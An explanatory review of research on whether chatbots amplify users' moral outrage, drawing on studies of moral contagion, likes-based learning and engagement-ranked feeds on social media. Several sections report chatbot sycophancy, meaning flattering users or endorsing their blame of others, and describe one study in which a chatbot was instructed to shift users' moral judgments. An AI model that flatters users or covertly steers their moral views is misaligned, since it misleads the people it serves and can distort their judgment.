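# Whether conversational AI amplifies moral outrage among its users

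## What moral outrage is and what it would mean for a chatbot to amplify it

Moral outrage is anger, disgust or contempt at something a person sees as a moral wrong, together with a wish to blame or punish whoever is responsible. Psychologists first studied it mostly in small groups and later on social media, which critics accuse of spreading it. People now tell chatbots such as ChatGPT about unfair bosses, selfish relatives and politicians they cannot stand, and the chatbot answers each person in private. Its answer may calm the anger, leave it unchanged or amplify it.

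Many people could be affected. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 percent of US teenagers and more than 20 percent of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Yet few researchers have measured outrage in people who had just talked to a chatbot. Most have measured something related, such as how extreme a person's opinions became or how willing the person was to apologize after a quarrel. To interpret that evidence correctly, we need to distinguish several similar ideas.

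### The parts of outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues had people label 26,000 tweets for moral outrage. A tweet counted if the writer was reacting to a violation of their own morals, felt emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. A tenant whose landlord keeps a deposit without giving a reason may meet all three conditions. If the tenant didn't think the landlord had done wrong, they would feel only frustration, as they might over a flat tire. The researchers then trained a program on the labels to detect outrage. Its results correlated only weakly (0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement) with those of a program that detects negative sentiment in general, so a negative tone is poor evidence of outrage.

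Some psychologists define moral outrage more narrowly. *Moved by Social Justice* distinguishes anger, which people feel when an injustice hits them or someone they care about, from moral outrage, in which they blame a third party or a system for breaking a moral rule. By that standard, the tenant is angry rather than outraged. The broader definition suits chatbots better because many complaints people bring to them are personal.

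The parts of outrage can also change independently. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments shifted substantially, toward strictness or leniency, but the effect did not extend to punishment. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* reports differences between emotions too. Anger was associated with a stronger motivation to punish in every form, while disgust was associated especially with gossip. Asking participants only how wrong an act was therefore measures just one part of outrage.

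Felt outrage, the emotion a person has, also differs from expressed outrage, which shows in what the person writes. Researchers usually measure felt outrage by asking people about it. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, participants read about a crime and rated ten words for anger, disgust and contempt from 1 to 7. Programs like the tweet classifier measure expressed outrage. People can express outrage without feeling it. The psychologist Molly Crockett has compared habitual online shamers to people who snack without being hungry, as Nautilus' *How Social Media Exploits Our Moral Emotions* (2018) recounts. Readers can also overestimate how outraged a writer feels. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they were at the time of posting, and observers of the same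 posts inferred more outrage than the writers reported. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found duplicated observations in the data, corrected the error and still reproduced the results.

### Moral-emotional language

Moral-emotional language consists of words that carry both a moral judgment and an emotion, such as "shameful" or "evil". Researchers commonly identify these words with two word lists, one moral and one emotional. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) used this method on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. It counted the 1,957 words on both lists as moral-emotional. Another 3,747 words were only on the moral list, and 25,358 were only on the emotional list. The tenant's complaint could use any of these kinds of words, or none.

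| Wording | The complaint |
|---|---|
| Neutral | My landlord kept my $900 deposit and has not told me why. |
| Emotional only | My landlord kept my $900 deposit and I am worried and miserable. |
| Moral only | My landlord kept my $900 deposit, which violates his duty to his tenants. |
| Moral-emotional | My landlord kept my $900 deposit. It is shameful, and the man is evil. |

All four wordings state the same facts. On social media, the last one often spreads further than the others, though on some topics it spreads less. Counting moral-emotional words is a crude way to measure outrage, because "faith" is among the words that Nautilus lists, and a person can write a furious message without using a word from any list.

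### Why chatbots tend to agree

Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. They then train it on sample conversations so that it answers a message instead of continuing it. In a further stage, called preference training, people compare replies to the same message, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people prefer.

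Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that is not warranted. One source of it is that people tend to like being agreed with. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) traces sycophancy at least partly to preference data that reward agreeable answers. The agreement need not concern a factual claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said.

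Users seem to like agreement up to a point, but how much they want is less clear. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic.

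Agreement is also different from comfort. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, distinguish three things a supportive reply can do. "That sounds really stressful" soothes the tenant. "He may still be getting quotes for repairs" offers another way to see the situation, which they call reframing. "He is taking advantage of you and he knows it" is endorsement, which means agreeing with the user about who caused the problem and who is to blame. Endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing, and its various forms appeared in 19 to 40 percent of the replies they examined. A reply's warmth is therefore a poor guide to whether it blames the landlord.

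### Outrage and polarization

Studies of political conversations with chatbots often measure polarization. Ideological polarization is the distance between political camps in their positions on issues, while affective polarization is dislike of and hostility toward the other camp. Two neighbors could come to agree on taxes and still grow to despise each other's party. A related measure, attitude extremity, is how far a person's view lies from the midpoint of a scale. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations with agreeing chatbots raised attitude extremity and that conversations with disagreeing ones lowered it. Attitude extremity is not a measure of outrage, because a person can hold an extreme view on gun control calmly, and a moderate can be livid about a corrupt mayor.

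Because these studies use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly how far a typical person's score falls from the average. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral chatbot. The gap of 0.19 points equals 0.20 SD, which psychologists usually call small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average user of the neutral chatbot was more satisfied than about 58 percent of those with the sycophantic one, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

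### The choice of comparison

A chatbot amplifies outrage if it leaves a person with more outrage than they would otherwise have had, so the answer depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tenant's outrage is 60 out of 100. After an hour of doing nothing it would be 50, because anger fades. A neutral reply from a chatbot would bring it to 45, and a reply that calls the landlord a crook would bring it to 55. A loyal friend would leave it at 65, and an hour of reading about landlords on social media would leave it at 70. The chatbot that called the landlord a crook has then amplified outrage compared with the neutral reply or no conversation, but reduced it compared with the friend or social media. A researcher who measured outrage only before and after the conversation would see a drop from 60 to 55 and conclude that the chatbot calms people down.

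An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar. They gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how strongly to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none, and then made their choice. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. The more sycophantic chatbot left people further apart than the ordinary one did, but no further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

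The experiment measured choices, and the researchers think useful information in the replies explains much of the convergence. A tenant with a grievance may be angrier and have less to learn from the replies, so the result is little direct evidence about outrage. It does show that whether sycophancy pushes people apart can depend on what it is compared with.

Human company is not a neutral baseline either. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with advice columnists and popular commenters on the forum site Reddit. When these people took an explicit position on a general advice question, they affirmed the asker's action 39 percent of the time. A close friend might well side with the asker more often than a columnist does. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which young adults who vented to a chatbot while upset had a larger drop in negative feelings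 than those who wrote in a journal, and *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier after talking to a chatbot than after journaling. We can't tell from either result how the chatbot would compare with a friend, or whether any wish to punish someone faded with the bad mood.

The right comparison depends on the question. A company deciding how its chatbot should answer angry people needs to compare the effect of its replies with that of a neutral reply. Someone asking whether society gets angrier as people move from feeds and friends to chatbots needs to know how much anger those feeds and friends were already causing or calming.

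### Three routes from a reply to outrage

A chatbot could frame a situation in moral-emotional terms that the user did not use. For example, the tenant might ask in neutral words how to get a deposit back, and the chatbot might reply with the phrase "shameless exploitation". If this framing affects users, it should first affect their judgment that something is wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions* showed that a chatbot can shift this judgment when instructed to do so. Whether ordinary replies shift it without such instructions is a separate question.

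More often, perhaps, the user is already angry and the chatbot endorses their interpretation of events. There is some reason to expect such agreement to feed outrage when it comes from other people. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* links stronger emotions of this kind to the belief that others condemn the offender too. But users may not count a chatbot's agreement as anyone's condemnation. The little direct evidence available is against amplification. In an additional study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral chatbot did. The study measured blame after a single conversation, so it doesn't show what happens to anger or what happens when someone returns to the same grievance repeatedly.

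The remaining way a chatbot could amplify outrage is through what its users show other people. Suppose the tenant asks for help with an online review, the chatbot drafts one full of moral-emotional words, and the tenant posts it. This increases expressed outrage even if the tenant stayed calm, so a survey of the tenant's feelings would miss it. Readers may then think the tenant was more outraged than they were, as Brady and colleagues found with tweets. To judge whether the chatbot amplified outrage, we should compare the posted review with the one the tenant would have written alone, which might have expressed more outrage.

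### Whether more outrage would be a bad thing

The psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argued in 2018 that researchers had overlooked the benefits of outrage, especially as a motive for collective action and for making sacrifices to help others, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. They cite a study, described by Penn State, in which women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. Those who became angry were more likely to intend to join action for equal pay, and more likely to take part in political action later. Spring added in Scientific American's *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?* that people tend to judge anger from marginalized groups more harshly, and that calls to tone it down can protect an unjust status quo. *The Moral Psychological Justification of Anger* offers a philosophical defense, drawing on the philosopher Axel Honneth's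 view that anger at deceit or humiliation moves people to struggle for the recognition that others have denied them.

Brady and Crockett, in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, replied to Spring and her colleagues that outrage can do good but that online it probably does more harm. They argued that anger makes people worse at weighing risks and long-term consequences, and that when outrage is easy to express, it no longer shows which causes matter most. In their example from 2018, much public anger went to an insult President Trump had tweeted while 245 migrant children in the United States were still separated from their parents. They also argued that outrage silences people, citing a survey in which 27 percent of US adults had held back from posting after witnessing harassment online. Webb (2025), in *Upon The Moral Pedestal*, adds a more private harm, that outrage can serve to make people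 feel morally superior.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. The studies in outrage's favor mostly show that angry people intend to act or do act. Brady and Crockett accept this but doubt whether the action works. Much of their case also depends on crowds, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no crowd until the user posts something. Neither side claims that less outrage is always better. If the landlord has no right to the deposit, a chatbot that talks the tenant out of being angry may leave the landlord with $900 he owes the tenant. But if the landlord has already mailed a list of damages, the tenant is angry at someone who did nothing wrong.

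## How moral-emotional language spreads on social media

Moral contagion is the finding that people share messages more often when the messages contain more moral-emotional words. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter, now called X. These studies measured sharing, and a reader can share a message without becoming angrier, so they are not direct evidence that the same words in a chatbot's reply would make its users angrier.

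### The original finding

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used a list of moral words and a list of emotional words, and classed the 159 words on both lists, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. Another 329 words were only moral ("duty") and 819 were only emotional ("fear"). They then tested how well the number of each kind of word in a tweet predicted its retweets, adjusting for other influences such as the writer's follower count and whether the tweet contained a link.

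Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19 percent more retweets for posts about gun control, 17 percent more for same-sex marriage and 24 percent more for climate change, or about 20 percent on average. Purely moral words were associated with a detectable difference in retweets only for climate change, where it was 4 percent. Purely emotional words predicted more sharing for same-sex marriage and climate change but not for gun control.

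The 20 percent increase compounds with each moral-emotional word. If tweets of some kind average 10 retweets without any such words, we would expect 12 with one, 14.4 with two, and 17.3 with three, which is a 73 percent increase rather than 60 percent. These are averages, and retweets were spread very unevenly. At least 70 percent of the tweets on each topic got none, so a furious tweet could easily get none too. The 20 percent figure also comes from comparing different tweets by different people, not from an experiment that added words to tweets.

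Moral-emotional words increased retweets more among users on the writer's political side than among those on the other side, by an estimated 20 percent for tweets about gun control and 34 percent for those about climate change. The gun control result only just reached statistical significance, and tweets about same-sex marriage showed no reliable difference. Brady and colleagues estimated each user's leaning from the accounts they followed and counted retweets from each side separately.

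The moral-emotional language that spread was not always outrage. In messages about same-sex marriage, most of which were positive at the time, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 percent more retweets and each negative one with 13 percent fewer. On climate change, only negative moral-emotional words predicted sharing. Anger was associated with more sharing on climate change but less on same-sex marriage, and disgust had no significant effect on any topic.

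### The letters X, Y and Z

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the 2017 results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, 380,471 tweets in all. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, by 15 percent per word for tweets about COVID-19 and 28 percent for tweets about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. After the researchers adjusted for the same influences as the 2017 study, the COVID-19 figure fell to 1 percent, which was not statistically significant. In tweets about the #MeToo movement, each moral-emotional word predicted 9 percent less sharing.

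Burton and colleagues also ran a deliberately absurd test, counting how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In four of the six collections of tweets, each additional letter predicted 1 to 13 percent more sharing. In five of the six, the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did on its own. They used the test to show that large collections of tweets contain many meaningless correlations, so finding a correlation again in new data is weaker evidence than it looks.

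Burton and colleagues also object that the result can depend on choices researchers make in their analysis. A few tweets get enormous numbers of retweets, and there is no obvious rule for whether to leave them out. Researchers also have no agreed list of influences to adjust for. When Burton and colleagues ran every combination of a set of defensible choices on their three largest collections, the effect of moral-emotional words was positive, negative or absent, depending on the collection and the choices.

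Their failures to find moral contagion are less convincing than their criticism of the method. The three smallest of the six collections showed no clear effect in either direction. In two of these, the margin of error included an increase of 12 percent per word. The third contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it had no ordinary tweets for comparison. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 151,035 tweets and shows a decrease.

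### More data, and a smaller effect

Brady and Jay Van Bavel answered with new data. *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) reported the first release, which added five more recent topics, including the killing of George Floyd and the dispute over masks during the pandemic. The final version, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), contains a replication with 849,266 messages, for which the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and a pooled estimate from 27 studies by five independent laboratories. The replication found 15 percent more sharing for each moral-emotional word. The pooled estimate was 12 percent, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 percent. FORRT's online atlas of replications gives the pooled figure as 13 percent in its entry *Emotion shapes the diffusion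 of moralized content in social networks*.

| Data | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word | Expected shares with three such words, if a message with none gets 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three topics, Brady and colleagues, 2017 | +20% | 17.3 |
| Registered replication, Brady and colleagues, 2025 | +15% | 15.2 |
| 27 pooled studies, Brady and colleagues, 2025 | +12% | 14.0 |
| #MeToo, Burton and colleagues | −9% | 7.5 |

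The correlation therefore seems real on average, though smaller than the original study suggested. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most favorable result, but it does not show that moral-emotional words cause more sharing. Burton and colleagues had already warned that researchers who follow a registered plan can still find a correlation that means little.

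The effect can also vary widely by topic. Li and colleagues compared posts about three kinds of controversy on the Chinese platform Weibo. Each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34 percent more reposts for misconduct by frontline officials such as police officers, 4 percent more for disputes over education policy, and 16 percent fewer for gender-based violence. They argue that people get angry when they can blame a particular person and respond differently when the cause is a system. Weibo's moderation may also contribute, because it is more likely to constrain posts that blame the system. If blame is the explanation, the complaint about the landlord and the deposit is similar to the police misconduct cases, since it has an obvious culprit.

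### What a word list misses

Counting words from a list cannot show who is angry at whom, or whether anyone is angry. One of the 2017 study's sample tweets with a moral-emotional word begins "Fighting #climatechange is fighting hunger", which is an appeal rather than an accusation. Burton and colleagues also checked the lists against people's judgments of which tweets expressed a moral view. Given one tweet that did and one that did not, a program using the lists would pick the moral one 83 percent of the time for #MeToo tweets, but only 52 percent of the time, about chance, for a collection containing hate speech.

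LLMs can read a whole sentence, so they might measure moral language better than word lists do. In the work in progress *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to measure the moral content of the nine collections from the 2017 and 2021 studies. Moral content predicted more sharing in seven of the nine, and the increase was often much larger than the one found with word lists. But the model was only slightly more accurate than the lists at recognizing moral tweets (72 percent, against 68 to 70 percent). It also measured moral content in general rather than moral-emotional words, so its larger figures can't be compared with the earlier estimates of 12 or 20 percent per word.

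### From sharing to anger

Even a perfect measure of a message's language would not show how angry its readers were. After a mass shooting, people may write angrier tweets about guns and also share more tweets about guns, without either causing the other. People who share an angry message may already have been angry, or may want to show which side they are on. Retweet counts also omit readers who found the message off-putting and scrolled past. In 2017, Brady and colleagues called for experiments on how exposure to moral-emotional language affects attitudes and behavior.

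*Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which reading emotional moral arguments about political issues strengthened participants' moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong. The effect lasted at least two weeks and appeared among both liberals and conservatives. Moral conviction is a closer measure of outrage than retweeting is, but a person can have it without being angry at anyone. By contrast, the British Psychological Society describes a study which concluded that outraged comments do little to persuade readers that someone has done wrong, and can increase sympathy for the person under attack.

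Replies are a little more informative than retweets because they contain the reader's own words. Solovev and Pröllochs (2022), in *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, examined about 35.5 million replies to tweets by members of the US Congress, television journalists and activists. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 9 to 21 percent higher odds that a reply was hateful. When they repeated the test with the letters X, Y and Z in place of moral-emotional words, they found almost no effect. The change is small in absolute terms. About 3.3 percent of the replies to a typical politician's tweet were hateful, and one more moral-emotional word would raise that to roughly 3.6 percent. We also don't know whom the replies attacked, so they could have come from opponents insulting the writer or from supporters who had picked up the writer's anger.

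### Petitions that spread without gaining signatures

If outraged posts make readers angry enough to act, they should lead to more than shares. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, using 1,286,442 posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. They measured expressed outrage rather than word counts, using the classifier that Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues had trained on labeled tweets.

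Posts linking to petitions got more likes and reposts when they expressed more outrage, but the petitions did not get more signatures. Words about helping others, words such as "we" and "us", and calls to action were all associated with more signatures, but had little or no relation to sharing.

Outrage indirectly brought petitions slightly more signatures by helping them reach more people through reposts. But among petitions with the same number of reposts, those whose posts expressed more outrage got slightly fewer signatures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Leach and colleagues suggest that expressing outrage may satisfy people enough that they feel less need to do anything else. They also suggest that outrage may matter mostly in the first days of a response to an injustice, before people organize.

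The study does not show which of these explanations is correct, because it is correlational and because people also find petitions outside X. Its results are still evidence against the idea that the spread of an outraged post measures how strongly it moves its readers. They also raise doubts about the defense of outrage as a motive for collective action, at least for action as modest as signing a petition.

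### Outrage at accurate information

Correcting a falsehood can increase outrage. On X, users can add community notes, short fact-checks that appear with a misleading post. In *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, Chuai, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,225,260 replies to 1,841 posts. After a note appeared, moral outrage in the replies rose by 16.0 percent, anger by 13.2 percent and disgust by 4.7 percent.

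Chuai and colleagues think the notes revealed a wrong that readers had not known about, which was that the writer had spread something false. Their evidence for a cause is better than a simple correlation between posts because they looked at how replies changed after a note appeared. But the note may have attracted a different, angrier set of people to reply, so individual readers may not have become more outraged.

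The result matters for judging chatbots because a reply can provoke outrage by being correct. If a tenant asks about a deposit deduction and learns that the landlord missed the 30-day legal deadline for explaining it, the tenant may well be angrier afterwards, even though the chatbot used no moral-emotional words and flattered nobody.

*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) found that misinformation provoked more outrage than trustworthy news on both Facebook and Twitter (now X). Misinformation drew more angry emojis on Facebook and more outraged comments on Twitter, according to Kellogg Insight's *Feeling outraged?* This doesn't conflict with the fact-check study, because that study compared replies to the same misleading posts before and after a correction.

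### Moral anger and the sharing of false news

Unlike counts of retweets, experiments can show whether anger itself makes people share more. In *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*, Dolan (2026) reports three experiments by Haoyang Jiang, Xiaozhe Peng and colleagues in China. In the first, 223 people read false headlines about acts ranging from neutral to seriously wrong. They were more willing to share the headlines about serious wrongs, especially after rating how moral the acts were.

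The second experiment separated anger from disgust, which definitions of outrage usually combine. Before deciding whether to share a false headline, 116 students rated their anger, their disgust or something neutral. Those who rated their anger were more willing than the others to share headlines from sources with low credibility. Rating disgust made no difference compared with the neutral task. A classifier that scores anger and disgust together as outrage would not detect this difference between them.

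In the third, 63 students wrote about a memory that made them intensely angry and then judged true and false headlines. The researchers used the speed and pattern of the students' choices to model how much evidence they needed before deciding, and found that angry students needed less. Angry students were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were quicker and less cautious in deciding to share.

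These experiments were small, and they measured willingness to share rather than actual sharing. Moral reflection can apparently have the opposite effect from anger on the decision to share. *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines* (Effron, Qiu and Shulman, 2026) found that moral deliberation made people less willing to share headlines they recognized as fake.

### Text written for one reader

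The figures for sharing per word don't measure a chatbot's effect on its user, because a private reply has no retweet count. The usual explanation of moral contagion also depends heavily on having an audience. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) attributes it to motivation, attention and design. People share moral-emotional messages partly to show loyalty to their group, the messages stand out among others, and platforms reward such messages with likes and wider distribution. In a private chat, the user has no group watching and no likes to learn from, and the reply doesn't have to stand out in a feed because the user asked for it.

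The figures apply again when the user publishes what the chatbot wrote. If the tenant posts a complaint with three moral-emotional words, it might get about 40 percent more shares than a comparable post with none, based on the pooled estimate. This assumes that the words cause the sharing and that readers treat a chatbot's draft like the human posts in the studies. Even if both assumptions hold, the petition study gives little reason to expect that the extra attention would bring the tenant more practical help.

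The experiment on moral conviction and the study of fact-checks are the better guides to the effect of a chatbot's private reply, because both concern what people do or think after reading something. They make it plausible that a chatbot could strengthen a user's sense of being wronged, either by framing the matter in moral terms or by supplying a damning fact. But both involved political or public content, and neither measured how angry a reader felt about a personal grievance. In the experiment with angry memories, participants became less cautious about headlines after writing about something that had made them angry, so a user who leaves a chat angrier might share the next story too quickly, even if it is unrelated to the grievance.

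## How likes, shares and ranked feeds encourage outrage

Moral contagion concerns how far a message spreads. Likes and shares may also affect its author, because people whose outraged posts do well may write more of them. Platforms also choose which posts other users see, and many favor posts they expect people to react to. There is fairly good evidence that likes affect what people express, but the evidence that ranked feeds change how people feel is more mixed, and the effects look small or brief.

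### Likes on one day and outrage on the next

In 2021, Brady and colleagues used their outrage classifier to test whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. They collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. About half of the users had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger's forcible removal from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

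The classifier matched the human labels for 75 percent of tweets, which leaves many errors, but people also disagree about what counts as outrage. When the researchers replaced one of eight expert labelers with the classifier, agreement within the group hardly changed. They had five liberals and five conservatives label each of the 16,000 training tweets about Kavanaugh so that the definition of outrage wouldn't reflect only one side's politics.

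The researchers then tested whether the likes and shares a user's outraged tweets received one day predicted how much outrage the user expressed the next. They adjusted for how often the user tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had expressed over the previous week. They also adjusted for feedback on tweets without outrage, because people who get more likes tend to tweet more of everything.

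When feedback on outraged tweets doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect can add up over time, especially for politicians and others with large followings. But likes had less effect on users who had been tweeting for longer, so the effect probably can't add up indefinitely. The researchers suspect that these users had made their larger adjustments when likes were still new to them.

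When the researchers repeated the test with negative sentiment in general instead of outrage, the effect of likes was about a third as large among the politically engaged users and absent among the others. The results for outrage held when they allowed for events on particular days, such as a scandal that angered many users. Still, these are correlations, and something the researchers did not measure could explain them.

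### The learning rule

Psychologists call this kind of learning reinforcement learning. A person does something, sees what reward follows, and becomes more likely to do it again if the reward was better than expected. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new tendency = old tendency + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

In symbols, this is *T*′ = *T* + *α*(*R* − *E*). The learning rate *α* sets how strongly a person responds to a surprise. If the reward matches what the person expected, the tendency doesn't change, however large the reward is.

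To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tenant whose landlord kept the deposit starts posting in an online group for renters. At first, 20 percent of the tenant's posts express outrage, and the tenant expects five likes for each of those. Every like above that expectation raises the share of outraged posts by half a percentage point, and every like below it lowers the share by the same amount. After each outraged post, the tenant's expectation moves halfway toward the number of likes the post received.

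| Outraged post | Likes expected | Likes received | Calculation | New tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 20 + 0.5 × (15 − 5) | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 25 + 0.5 × (12 − 10) | 26% |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 26 + 0.5 × (7 − 11) | 24% |

The 12 likes for the second post hardly matter because the tenant now expects about that many. Seven likes would have been a pleasant surprise at the start, but by the third post they are a disappointment. The changes in this example are much larger than those on Twitter, where doubling the feedback would raise a 20 percent tendency to about 20.5 percent.

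Brady and colleagues also tested whether unexpected feedback affects outrage as the rule predicts. They compared the feedback for a user's outraged tweets on one day with the average for the seven days before it. Both groups of users expressed more outrage after getting more feedback than usual. Getting less than usual had no consistent effect, perhaps because people notice likes more readily than missing likes.

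Likes also affect how often people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three discussion forums. Instagram users posted again roughly eight hours sooner, or after about 18 percent less time, when they had been getting relatively more likes. A model based on reward learning fit the behavior of about 70 percent of these users better than a model in which likes had no effect.

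To test whether likes affect how often people post, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people share memes for 25 minutes and changed the average number of likes halfway through. Participants waited about 11 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce. The experiment supports the idea that likes work as rewards, but it wasn't about outrage and doesn't show that likes make anyone angrier.

### Learning from what others post

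People can also learn what to post by watching others, which psychologists call norm learning. Before posting, the tenant could scroll through the renters' group and see whether its members rant about landlords or calmly swap legal advice.

Brady and colleagues looked for norm learning on Twitter by estimating the political leanings of the users in their study and of more than 27 million accounts that those users followed or were followed by. Users with politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for how extreme the users themselves were. These users also responded less to likes. Brady and colleagues suggest that someone who already sees a lot of outrage in their feed has little left to learn from likes, or has come to accept outrage as the normal way to talk.

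The Twitter data can't rule out that outraged people simply choose extreme networks. The researchers also did not measure how much outrage those networks contained, because classifying the tweets of so many accounts would have taken too much computing power. They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each and controlled both the feed and the likes.

Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network. For some, nine of the tweets expressed outrage and showed about ten times as many likes as the rest. For others, all 12 were neutral. In each of 30 rounds, participants then chose whether to share an outraged tweet or a neutral one. They could earn a bonus by collecting likes, which they believed came from earlier participants.

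In one experiment, people saw either an outraged or a neutral feed, then chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet over several rounds. Outraged tweets usually earned more likes in both groups. In the first round, before any likes came in, people who had seen the outraged feed favored the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed favored the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to 1. Likes then raised the odds of choosing an outraged tweet by about 10 percent per round after the neutral feed but by only 4 percent after the outraged feed, which matches the weaker effect of likes in extreme networks on Twitter.

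The other experiment rewarded participants for following the norm they had seen, so those shown the neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets. They learned to choose neutral tweets at least as quickly as the other group learned to choose outraged ones. People can therefore also learn restraint from likes, if their audience rewards it.

These experiments are better evidence of cause than the Twitter data, but they are more artificial. The participants, all liberals, chose between tweets other people had written, and the researchers told them to learn what the network liked. Someone could do this well without feeling anything about the topics. Brady and colleagues stress that all their results concern expressed outrage. They say social media may separate it from felt outrage, so that people keep posting angrily after they have tired of being angry.

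### Overestimating how angry others are

In a later study of Twitter, Brady and colleagues found that readers overestimate how outraged writers are, so a person who learns norms from a feed may learn the wrong ones. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) reports that the writers described their feelings within 15 minutes of posting about American politics, and that the 650 observers judged happiness more accurately than outrage.

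The researchers then showed people artificial feeds of either outraged or more neutral political tweets. According to Northwestern University, those who saw the outraged feed thought the platform's average user was more outraged, basing this on just a few especially angry tweets. They also rated new outraged tweets as more appropriate for the platform. Carriere reproduced these results too, including a large difference in how much outrage people perceived in the network.

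Together with norm learning, this suggests a cycle in which a few furious posts make outrage seem normal, people express more of it to fit in, and the next readers see even more. This could happen even if everyone felt less angry than they sounded. However, the researchers tested parts of the cycle separately, and people who judge an outraged tweet to be appropriate may not write one themselves.

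### What an engagement-based feed selects

Most large platforms rank posts partly by engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and viewing time they expect a post to get. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. If people engage more with outraged posts, a feed ranked this way will show more of them, even if nobody at the company intends that.

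In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Because both feeds reflect whom a user follows, comparing them gives better evidence about the algorithm than retweet counts do.

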